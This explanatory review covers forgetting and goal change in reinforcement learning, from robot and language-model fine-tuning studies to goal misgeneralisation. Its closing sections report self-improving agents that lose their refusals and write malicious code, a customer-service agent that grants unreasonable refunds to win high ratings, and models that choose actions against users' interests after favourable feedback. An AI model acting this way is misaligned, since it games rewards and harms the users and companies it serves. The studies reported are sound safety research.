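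Turning detection on also gave ENA room for more saved policies and reset some of its statistics, so Vicco Zarate and Vicco can't say which of these changes helped. ENA could switch policies during the test, while each of the other agents had only one. They didn't compare ENA with other methods that keep separate policies, and they tried only one order of training conditions in each environment. ENA also needs to reset its environment and test candidate networks in copies of it, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible for a physical robot.

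The old conditions returned only after learning had stopped, so the study covers only part of an A-B-A test. It measures what the agents kept but not how quickly they could relearn the rest. PPO first mastered Jupiter in a median of about 48,000 steps, out of 2.5 million it trained for there, while ENA took about 106,000. If PPO could relearn Jupiter that quickly, its forgetting might matter little in a simulator. Vicco Zarate and Vicco acknowledge that a strong policy that has forgotten something may then be more useful than a weaker one that has kept everything.

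## Do large pretrained models forget less?

The forgetting experiments described so far used small networks, most of which had learned only a handful of tasks. Many newer agents start from a pretrained model, a network with billions of weights already trained on a large and varied collection of text, images or robot recordings. These models can forget too, and how much they forget seems to depend more on how they learn the new task than on their size. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning protects them from forgetting.

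### Learning from examples and learning from reward

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce examples of correct answers. When the examples are recordings of someone operating a robot, researchers call this imitation learning.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-weight language model, Qwen 2.5, and a 7-billion-weight robot model, OpenVLA. Each copy of the language model learned one new task: solving maths problems, answering chemistry questions or using software tools. OpenVLA learned to pick up a can in simulation. The paper measured forgetting by testing the language model on six standard tests of other abilities, such as general knowledge and writing code, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

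The reinforcement learning was on-policy, and the reward depended only on success. The language model was trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The examples for supervised fine-tuning came from other models. DeepSeek R1, for instance, generated the worked solutions to the maths problems.

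To compare the methods fairly, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and found the best old-task score each method reached at each level of new-task performance. As new-task performance rose, old-task scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was sharpest in maths, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on the old ones.

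Using a larger model didn't prevent forgetting. When the supervised chemistry training was repeated on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, the larger models started with better general abilities, but all three lost a substantial part of those abilities in reaching high accuracy in chemistry.

A model's test score can drop for trivial reasons, such as a change in how it formats answers. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore also compared how the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

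### Why on-policy learning stays close to the base policy

Most tasks have more than one solution, and some solutions are closer than others to what the model already does. Suppose a robot arm can pull a drawer's handle with its fingertips, hook the handle from the side, or push the drawer, which never opens it. The table shows the arm's base policy and three fine-tuned policies that each open the drawer 95% of the time. The last column gives the KL divergence between the base policy and each fine-tuned policy, with the base policy first in the formula.

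| Policy | Fingertips | Hook | Push | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After on-policy learning | 0.855 | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| After copying a person who hooks | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 2.72 |
| After copying a person who uses fingertips | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The arm can only reinforce attempts it makes. It uses its fingertips nine times as often as it hooks, so if it copied its own successful attempts, it would keep that ratio, as in the second row. (Ordinary gradient steps would shift the ratio slightly towards the fingertips, because the arm practises that method more.) A human demonstrator may prefer a method the arm hardly ever uses, and copying that person moves the policy much further for the same success rate.

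Shenfeld and colleagues prove that when the reward is 1 or 0, discarding the base policy's failures gives the policy closest to the base policy among those that always succeed, where the closest policy has the smallest KL(new ‖ base). They also prove that policy-gradient learning converges to the closest successful policy it can represent, under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result for them.

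Their proof also shows how far the closest successful policy is from the base policy. If the base policy succeeds with probability $p$, the distance is

$$D_{KL} = -\ln p$$

The formula gives 0.69 nats for a model that succeeds half the time, 4.6 for one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and 9.2 for one that succeeds once in ten thousand. On-policy learning should therefore protect old skills least when the obstacle is most unfamiliar. This is an inference from the formula, and Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test it.

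They did test another explanation, that reinforcement learning protects old skills because it also learns from wrong answers. They trained the model on the chemistry questions in four ways. Two methods used the model's own answers, and one of these used only the correct ones. The other two used answers from outside, and one of these included wrong answers. The model forgot less when it trained on its own answers, whether or not they included wrong ones.

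### Predicting forgetting from the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues also claim that one number predicts how much a model forgets. It is the average KL divergence between the base policy $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned policy $\pi$ on inputs $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new}}\bigl[D_{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \parallel \pi(\cdot \mid x))\bigr]$$

This would be useful in practice because nobody needs the old data to calculate it.

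Training a large model hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so most of the evidence comes from a small image-recognition network. It first learned to recognise clothes and to sort handwritten digits into even and odd by naming any digit of the right kind, so "0" or "8" was as good an answer as "4" for a picture of a 4. The researchers then trained it only on digits and measured how well it still recognised clothes. Across about 500 trained versions per method, a single curve relating KL to forgetting fitted the results of both supervised and reinforcement learning. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation ($R^2$ = 0.96). Using the size of the weight changes instead of KL gave an $R^2$ of 0.58 at best. For the language models, the $R^2$ for KL was 0.71.

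Another test separated the effect of the learning method from that of how much training changed the network's behaviour. One set of labels for supervised training called every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1", which the network had no particular tendency to do. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated a set of "oracle" labels, which were always correct but otherwise as close as possible to the network's existing outputs. Supervised training on the oracle labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training can therefore preserve old skills if the examples resemble what the model already tends to do, like the fingertip demonstrations in the drawer example.

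Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger change on the new task does more damage to old ones. They didn't test the largest current models or agents that learn from a replay buffer. They fitted separate curves for the image network and the language models, so a KL of 0.5 in one system doesn't indicate how much another would forget.

### A benchmark with less familiar tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests underestimated forgetting in reinforcement learning. One study used datasets released two to seven years before the model it tested, so the model's pretraining data might have included similar material. Another based its conclusions on a single jigsaw task.

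Luo and colleagues built their own benchmark, MRCL, from five tasks that combine images and text: questions from medical books, navigation, maths, visual puzzles and financial charts. The datasets came out between May and October 2025, and each has 1,400 to 8,000 training examples. They chose tasks on which the model scored poorly and gave the correct answers relatively low probability. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL, which accepts images as well as text, on the tasks one after another.

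The table shows the results for the version with 4 billion weights. The last column follows from the other two because the model has had no chance to forget the final task, so all of the loss comes from the first four tasks.

| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end | Average loss on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 28 points |
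| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 14 points |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 8 points |
| GSPO, a related algorithm | 70.1% | 55.9% | 18 points |

Models with 2, 4 and 8 billion weights all forgot during reinforcement learning, but they forgot more during supervised fine-tuning. Across the three sizes, they lost 25 to 28 points with supervised fine-tuning and 12 to 19 with GRPO and GSPO without a penalty. GSPO's advantage can't be due to learning less, because at 4 billion weights the model trained with GSPO learned more than the one trained with supervised fine-tuning and still lost less.

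The models also lost some of the abilities they had before this training. On eleven other measures of visual reasoning, the 4-billion-weight model averaged 59.5% at the start. After all five tasks, it averaged 53.1% with GRPO, 50.9% with GSPO and 44.9% with supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues had found almost no loss of this kind with reinforcement learning, but their models learned only one new task each.

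### Measuring the change on the old task

Luo and colleagues argue that a model forgets because its behaviour changes on old tasks, so that is where to measure KL. They prove an upper limit on the loss:

$$\text{loss on the old task} \le B\sqrt{\frac{H \cdot D_{KL}}{2}}$$

$B$ is the range of possible rewards and $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence per token, with the old policy as the first argument, averaged over old questions and partial answers written by the old policy.

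The proof has three main steps:

1. The average reward can't change by more than $B$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new policies give to any set of answers.
2. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between whole answers.
3. A model writes one token at a time, so $D$ is the sum of the divergences at each token, or $H$ times their average.

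With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of 100 tokens and a KL of 0.0002 per token, the model can have lost at most $\sqrt{100 \times 0.0002/2} = 0.1$, or 10 percentage points of accuracy, on the old task.

This limit quickly becomes too loose to be useful. At a KL of 0.02 per token it reaches 1, which allows the model to lose everything. The arm whose probability of closing its gripper fell from 0.9 to 0.6 had a KL of 0.23 per step. Over ten steps, the formula gives a limit of about 1.07, although the loss can't exceed 1. The model may therefore still have a skill when its KL on the old task is high, though a low KL does show that the skill is safe.

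Many reinforcement-learning algorithms include a penalty that keeps the policy close to an earlier version, with closeness measured on the current task. Luo and colleagues conclude that this penalty doesn't prevent forgetting and makes new tasks harder to learn, but their results are slightly more favorable to it. In a model with 4 billion weights, the penalty reduced GRPO's forgetting from 14 points to 8 and reduced new learning by less than a point. In a model with 2 billion weights, it also reduced forgetting, but the model learned so much less that its final accuracy was two points lower than without the penalty.

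They also suggest that Shenfeld and colleagues partly credited this penalty for the low forgetting in their experiments. But Shenfeld's team trained its main reinforcement-learning models without a KL penalty and used KL to measure how far the models had moved.

### Do the two claims about KL conflict?

The two-weight robot shows how both claims can be right. Its weights started at (3, 0), and it could learn in two ways to go left at the obstacle with probability 0.95.

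| Final weights | KL at the obstacle | KL in the old situation | Probability of the correct choice in the old situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.15, −3.80) | 2.17 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| (3, −5.93) | 2.17 | 0 | 0.95 |

The KL in the old situation distinguishes the robot that forgot from the one that didn't, whereas the KL at the obstacle is the same in both rows. For a single choice, the limit on the loss in the first row is $\sqrt{0.44/2} = 0.47$, and the actual loss is 0.41.

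However, a robot that trains only at the obstacle always follows the path to the first row. Both KL values rise together along that path, so new-task KL predicts the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues worked under similar conditions. In each experiment, their models started from the same base policy, learned the same new task and never practised the old ones. The prediction will probably be less reliable for a method that deliberately protects old behaviour, such as Luo and colleagues' CPO algorithm, which aims for something like the second row. Luo and colleagues accept that new-task KL can stand in for old-task KL when the tasks are similar enough.

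The results conflict mainly on how much reinforcement learning forgets, and several differences between the experiments could explain this. MRCL trains the model on five new tasks in a row instead of one, and it tests skills the model has only just learned as well as older ones. The tasks were also hard for the model, which averaged only about 35% on them before training. If a low starting success rate forces a policy to move further, as the formula $-\ln p$ suggests, that alone would make forgetting worse. Training the same model on each MRCL task separately would help separate these explanations.

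### Robot models trained by reinforcement learning

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot movements. Two studies from March 2026 concluded that these models resist forgetting, but a third from May found severe forgetting with data from physical robots. Only one of the three is mainly about reinforcement learning.

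In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of OpenVLA on sequences of simulated tasks. They used GRPO without rehearsal, which would have mixed stored examples of old tasks into the new training. They measured forgetting as the average fall in a task's success rate after the model learned later tasks.

| Set of tasks | Success before training | Success at the end | Forgetting |
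|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial arrangements | 57% | 81% | 0.3 points |
| Different objects | 56% | 93% | 1.0 points |
| Longer jobs | 83% | 90% | −2.4 points |

The negative figure means the model got better at earlier tasks while learning later ones. Its success on tasks it had never trained on also rose, by 3 to 6 points. Forgetting remained low when the researchers changed the camera position, lighting or task order, and when they extended the sequence to 30 tasks.

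They trained the model with LoRA, a method that freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a smaller correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, so the correction can change the layer in only a limited number of directions. This number is called the correction's rank. Here the rank was 32, and the corrections contained about 100 million adjustable numbers.

Hu and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time, using the spatial tasks:

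| Change | Forgetting | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 points | 81% |
| Imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning | 78.7 points | 30% |
| No LoRA | 40.9 points | 7% |
| A network with 12 million weights | 11.4 points | 13% |

The small network's forgetting score understates how much ability it lost. Its success rate fell from about 67% before this training to 13% afterwards, but the score counts only what a model loses after it has trained on a task, and the small network had lost much of its ability before then.

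Hu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, a large pretrained network and LoRA are all necessary. The evidence on LoRA is less clear than it looks in the table. Without LoRA, the weights changed about nine times as much by one standard measure, so part of the damage may come simply from larger changes. The low rank doesn't seem to be essential, since forgetting was only 0.6 points with rank-512 LoRA. The language models that Shenfeld and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning also kept their old abilities, even though their weight changes had full rank.

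### Robot models that imitate demonstrations

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, studied imitation learning instead. They trained two pretrained models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, on sequences of ten simulated tasks and compared them with small networks trained from scratch. In their main tests they used rehearsal, which meant keeping 1,000 recorded moments from each earlier task, about 20% of the data, and training on them alongside the new task.

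With that much rehearsal, GR00T forgot an average of 2.7 points and Pi0 improved by 1.6, while the small networks forgot 13 to 25. With 2% rehearsal, the pretrained models forgot roughly 10 to 20 points and the small networks 40 to 50. Without rehearsal, the pretrained models forgot 56 to 76 points on the two sets of tasks where this was tested. Their resistance to forgetting therefore depended on at least a little practice on the old tasks.

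Pretraining mattered most when the model had little earlier data to rehearse. At 20% rehearsal, neither the pretrained Pi0 nor a copy that started from random weights forgot anything on average, but the pretrained model succeeded at 86% of its tasks, compared with 66% for the copy.

A pretrained model can also relearn a lost skill quickly. Liu and colleagues trained Pi0 on one further task with only 0.2% rehearsal, which caused heavy forgetting. They then reused the part of the network that processes images and language and retrained the model on the earlier task. It regained its best success rate in 6% to 11% of the original number of training steps, while a small network needed 33% to 187%. Much of what Pi0 needed for the task was evidently still in its weights, even though it performed worse.

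That recovery used all the original demonstrations. Relearning by trial and error could take much longer, as the work of Schaul and colleagues suggests.

### Tests with physical robots

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) see three problems with the simulated tests. The tasks are too alike, and the models may have seen them in pretraining. Researchers also tend to scale the robot's movements using statistics from the whole sequence of tasks, including those the model hasn't reached yet. A robot in use wouldn't have statistics for future tasks.

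They recorded 4,000 demonstrations on physical robot arms, covering five tasks for one arm and five for two arms, such as stacking objects and folding clothes. They trained π0.5, a pretrained model, by imitation on each group of five tasks in turn. They scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completing some of the steps.

Without rehearsal, the model lost 81 points on the earlier one-arm tasks and 69 on the earlier two-arm tasks. With rehearsal, it averaged 97 at the end of both sequences and got slightly better at the earlier tasks. Storing 2% of the demonstrations was enough to prevent any average loss. The model also had to practise the stored demonstrations often enough. It lost 21 points when only 5% of its training batches came from them.

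The table puts the three studies together. They used different models and somewhat different measures, so only the large differences mean much.

| Study | Learning method | Robots | Rehearsal | Points forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Reinforcement | Simulated | None | −2.4 to 1.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | Imitation | Simulated | None | 79 |
| Liu and colleagues | Imitation | Simulated | None | 56 to 76 |
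| Liu and colleagues | Imitation | Simulated | 2% | about 10 to 20 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Imitation | Physical | None | 69 to 81 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Imitation | Physical | 2% | about 0 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that real-world data causes more forgetting than the earlier simulations suggested, but most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing a model that rehearsed with one that didn't. Models that learned by imitation without rehearsal also forgot most of their earlier tasks in simulation, and the physical robots did better than the simulated ones with 2% rehearsal.

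These results also show that size and pretraining alone don't protect a model, since all the models in the table have both. Low forgetting without rehearsal appears only with reinforcement learning, which none of the three studies tried on a physical robot. In most of the tests by Hu and colleagues, the model could already do the new tasks more than half the time. One exception was a kitchen simulation, where Pi0 started at about 19% success. It forgot nothing there, but it only reached 30%, so it had learned little that could have displaced its older skills. A harder test would be a task the robot has never completed, such as opening a drawer that it has never managed to open.

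## Can further learning change what an agent pursues?

The experiments so far measured how often agents succeeded at gripping cylinders, parking cars and answering questions. When an agent's success rate falls, it may have lost the skill, or it may still have the skill but use it to pursue a different goal. Suppose an operator puts the cylinder back on the table after the arm has learned to open the drawer. If the arm reaches for the cylinder and drops it, it has lost a skill. If it picks the cylinder up cleanly but shuts it in the drawer instead of placing it on its mark, its goal has changed.

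A policy network does not store a goal separately, so an observer has to infer the goal from behaviour, by looking for an outcome that the agent keeps bringing about from different starting points and despite obstacles. Some behaviour could reflect either a lost skill or a lost goal. An arm that ignores the cylinder may be unable to grip it, or may no longer tend to try. To find out which, the operator could stand the cylinder in front of the drawer. If the arm lifts it out of the way, it can still grip.

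### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also pursue the wrong aim without further learning. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it is what happened when the arm moved a coffee cup because the cylinder was out of sight. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. They then stopped the training and put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

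The agent's weights were the same before and after the coin moved. In training, going right had earned the same reward as going to the coin, so moving the coin only exposed a rule the agent had already learned. When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often.

An agent can miss the coin because it pursues the wrong goal or because it gets stuck on an obstacle, and Langosco and colleagues give a formal way to distinguish the two failures. They compare how probable the agent's path is if it is heading for some goal, averaged over possible goals, with how probable it is under a policy that has no goal, averaged over possible policies. They classify a failure as goal misgeneralisation when the path earns low reward and the goal-directed explanation fits it better. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability above 99.9% that an agent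 heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

The CoinRun agent's policy and its critic had learned different things. In levels where the agent could walk through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it reached the wall, even though its critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of it. If the agent had resumed learning, the critic's estimates would at first have made steps beyond the wall less likely, so the agent's aim might have shifted from "go right" to "stop at the wall". This is an inference, because the experiment involved no further learning.

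### Training on one goal and then another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that go on to learn a second goal. Their agents moved through small mazes, each containing one object. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Each object was a black, red or blue cross, plus sign, diamond or ring, giving 12 combinations.

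Brown and Young trained one PPO agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then copied every agent eight times and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. Blue would have mirrored red, because each occupies one colour channel of the image. That gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

After training, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one, if either, it reached first within 200 steps. They used 24 objects, including green ones and two shapes that no agent had trained on, and ran 100 attempts for each of the 276 possible pairs. These 108 agents had never met two objects in one maze, so training had never rewarded choosing one object over another.

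Their choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, similar to a chess rating, with a larger gap between two objects' scores meaning a more predictable choice. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often 89.7% of the time. That figure excludes near-ties and covers about 300 agents, because it also includes agents that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

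Shape usually affected the scores more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent learns to pursue seems to depend on details of the images and the training, so it is hard to predict.

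The earlier goal still affected behaviour after the second stage of training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses went for crosses, but it also kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the earlier goal scored much higher than in comparable agents that had never trained on them.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal's other feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did, and its preference for red grew instead. This is probably because an agent already drawn to red objects does well on red crosses from the start, which leaves little for training to correct. Rewards usually dipped when the goal changed, but Brown and Young saw no dip in some runs where the agent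 already favoured a feature of the new goal.

Reversing the order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but it made little difference otherwise.

### How latent policy gradients predict an aim

Brown and Young also developed a method, called latent policy gradients, for predicting these preferences from an agent's training history. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, $w$, and simulates training on those.

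A vector $\phi$ describes each object, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. The object's value to the agent is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $S$ is a matrix that sets how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how far it confuses one feature with another. If the goal $g$ is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $p = e^{v_g}/(1+e^{v_g})$. Simulated training raises

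$$J = p + \tau\,h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The term $h(p)$ is the entropy, which is largest at $p = 0.5$, so it keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The gradient is

$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v_g)\,p(1-p)\,S^{T}\phi_g$$

This is zero only when $v_g = 1/\tau$, so learning stops there. Every update points in the same direction, $S^T\phi_g$, just as every update at the obstacle moved the two-weight robot along one line. The numbers therefore end at

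$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - v_g}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^{T}\phi_g$$

where $v_g$ is the goal's value before this stage of training. The change is proportional to the gap between the value the goal needs and the value it already has.

In a simple version, the agent learns all features equally fast and never confuses them. Every feature starts at 0. With $\tau = 0.5$, training stops when the goal is worth 2.

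| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross | Value of earlier goal | Value of latest goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none | 2 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |

In the second row, training on red crosses doesn't affect the values of blue and diamond, so the agent ends up with two equal goals. In a maze containing both objects, it would go for each 47% of the time and for neither 6% of the time.

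In the third row, a red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage starts, because it is red. Training adds only 1 more, split between red and cross, so the cross shape ends at 0.5, half its value in the first row. Red diamonds are then worth more than red crosses, and this simplified agent would choose the red diamond, its older goal, 62% of the time when offered both. Psychologists see a similar effect in animal conditioning and call it blocking. An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

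Brown and Young fitted $S$, $\tau$ and a common starting value, 57 numbers in all, to the real agents' recorded choices. They then predicted the choices of agents whose training histories they had held out, and compared these predictions with those from simpler assumptions. The table shows the average KL divergence between the actual and predicted choices, where lower is better.

| Assumption | KL divergence |
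|---|---|
| Every outcome is equally likely | 0.368 |
| Only the latest goal matters | 0.207 |
| All goals matter, but not their order | 0.155 |
| Full method | 0.153 |

The assumption that only the latest goal matters, which would hold if further training completely overwrote the earlier goal, fits clearly worse than the assumptions that include the earlier goal. Accounting for the order of training barely improves the average fit, although order matters in particular cases. The method also worked when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one goal and used it to predict agents with two. The divergence was then 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the assumption that only the latest goal matters.

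### Adding an aim instead of replacing one

Later training can therefore add a new aim without removing the old one. An operator who retrains a robot arm to fetch bottles instead of cups may end up with an arm that fetches both. The operator would miss this if they tested the arm with only bottles on the table.

This doesn't contradict the heavy losses in the parking and robot-arm experiments. Brown and Young's agents had to find their way through mazes in both stages, so they kept practising the skill that both goals needed. The second stage also gave them no reason to drop the earlier goal, because the old object was never there to distract them. Brown and Young derive a separate gradient for mazes that contain an unrewarded object $d$, which the agent reaches with probability $p_d$. It points in the direction

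$$(1-p)\,S^{T}\phi_g - p_d\,S^{T}\phi_d$$

The second term lowers the value of the unrewarded object's features. By this formula, putting the old object in the new mazes as a distraction should weaken the agent's old goal. In the simple version above, an agent trained on blue diamonds would lose some of its preference for blue and for diamonds.

The evidence comes from one kind of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze, with one run for each training history. Brown and Young suggest that much longer training might make the earlier values less important. They tested only two stages, so it is unclear what happens to an old preference after a fifth or tenth goal.

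### When one view calls for two different actions

Brown and Young's agents could see which object was in the maze, so one policy could serve both goals. Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, in *Same State, Different Task*, examine goals that give the agent no such clue. Suppose an arm faces a cup on its left and a bottle on its right. On some days its job is to fetch the cup and on other days the bottle, but nothing in the camera image shows which. If the policy reaches left with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $p$ on cup days and $1-p$ on bottle days. With equal numbers of both, the average is

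$$\frac{p+(1-p)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of $p$. The two-weight robot could have kept both its skills with different weights. Here no weights will do, and neither a larger network nor practice on the old job can help.

Practice on both jobs can even produce a policy that is wrong for each. Kessler and colleagues rewarded an agent for holding a pendulum at +90°, then at −90°, switching every 20,000 steps. With experience from both tasks in a shared replay buffer, the agent learned to hold the pendulum at 0°. If the penalty is the squared distance from the target, the average penalty at angle $x$ is

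$$\frac{(x-90)^2+(x+90)^2}{2} = x^2 + 8100$$

which is lowest at $x = 0$. Kessler and colleagues call such a clash of goals interference and distinguish it from forgetting. Theirs is a narrower meaning than the usual one of spillover through shared weights.

Kessler and colleagues built an agent, OWL, that shares its early layers across tasks but has a separate output layer for each one. When it isn't told which task it faces, it tries the output layers and increasingly picks the one whose predictions best match the rewards it receives. They tested it on five grid worlds that had walls in different places but could look the same from the starting square. OWL's success rate was 0.85 when they told it which world it was in and 0.59 when it had to work this out. An agent with one output layer and a shared buffer scored 0.01.

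A simpler remedy, where available, is to include the goal $g$ in the policy's input, giving $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. Without the goal as input, a robot arm that learns to fetch the bottle has to stop fetching the cup. This overwriting is unavoidable, and it is also what the operator wants if the arm will never need to fetch the cup again.

### Language-model agents that train themselves

A language-model agent usually gets its goal in words, so it can tell one job from another. Developers train these agents to refuse some jobs, such as writing malicious software. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents still refuse such jobs after improving themselves. The researchers call self-improvement with undesirable or harmful results "misevolution".

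Some of the systems Shao and colleagues tested change their own weights. In Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns from its attempts to solve them. They tested versions with 7 and 14 billion weights, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AgentGen, built on the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, generates environments and planning tasks and trains on those. On standard tests of how models respond to harmful requests, all of these models became less safe after self-training. In a separate run, they checked Absolute-Zero every 10 steps for 200 steps and saw its safety decline gradually. They report a decline even when the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

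SEAgent, a 7-billion-parameter agent that operates a computer, focuses its training on the kinds of steps where it recently failed. Before self-training, it refused harmful or biased instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and clicked on the sites. Shao and colleagues describe this as catastrophic forgetting of risk awareness.

These results are better explained by a lost habit than by a new aim. SEAgent did what users asked before and after self-training, but it lost the habit of making an exception for harmful requests. Self-training on ordinary tasks gives an agent no practice in refusing, just as training on the drawer gave the arm no practice with cylinders. The tests that showed little forgetting in language models after reinforcement learning covered abilities such as general knowledge and coding, so they don't show whether refusals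 survive. To show a changed aim, an agent would have to do harm that nobody had asked for and keep finding ways to do it.

Greater ability could also explain part of the decline. Some of the Absolute-Zero models started from "base" versions, which normally haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Such a model may answer a harmful request safely only because its answer is useless. If self-training makes its answers more competent, its safety score falls even though it hasn't forgotten how to refuse or acquired a new goal.

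Shao and colleagues tried to restore safe behavior in one 7-billion-parameter Absolute-Zero model with a short round of safety training. Its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

### When the weights stay fixed

Other agents improve themselves by writing notes, tools or procedures for later use. SE-Agent solves programming problems, summarises what worked and adds the summaries to its instructions. Shao and colleagues ran it for three rounds with Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter model, then asked it to write malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its rate of producing harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, it neither refused nor produced harmful code.

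The model can't have forgotten how to refuse, because its weights didn't change. The same model had a refusal rate of 99.4% without the notes, so removing them should bring the refusals back. Even adding a sentence that told the agent to treat the notes only as reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. The policy as a whole has drifted, since the notes help determine the agent's actions, but the cause is a changed input and not interference between weights.

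A simulated customer-service agent came closer to changing its aim. Between rounds 50 and 60 of a test, it refunded a customer whose request was unreasonable and received a high rating. Its previously stable rate of unsafe responses then jumped. The agent had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 histories in which a questionable action coincided with good feedback. When given these histories as memories, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had brought good feedback in more than 60% of cases, even though it went against the interests of the user or the company. They never did so without the memories.

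Even so, the refunds could be a habit and not an aim. One could test this by making refunds stop earning high ratings. An agent with a habit would go on giving refunds for a while, whereas an agent pursuing ratings would look for something else that pleases customers, such as flattery. (Flattery was the problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which did change the weights.)

Refusals can also disappear without any change in what the model tends to do. Shao and colleagues let a program called AFlow search for the best way to organise a coding agent. It arrived at a procedure in which the model makes three attempts and a further step combines them into one answer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If the three attempts were independent and the last step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did, with probability

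$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

That is close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are probably not fully independent, so the match may be partly luck, but selection alone could explain much of the fall. Shao and colleagues did find that the combining step selected more detailed and more harmful answers.

### Did self-improvement cause the failures?

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, argue that comparing average scores before and after self-improvement doesn't show what caused a particular failure, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run and some failures would have happened anyway. Their benchmark therefore pairs each self-improving agent with a copy that can't update itself and gives both the same tasks.

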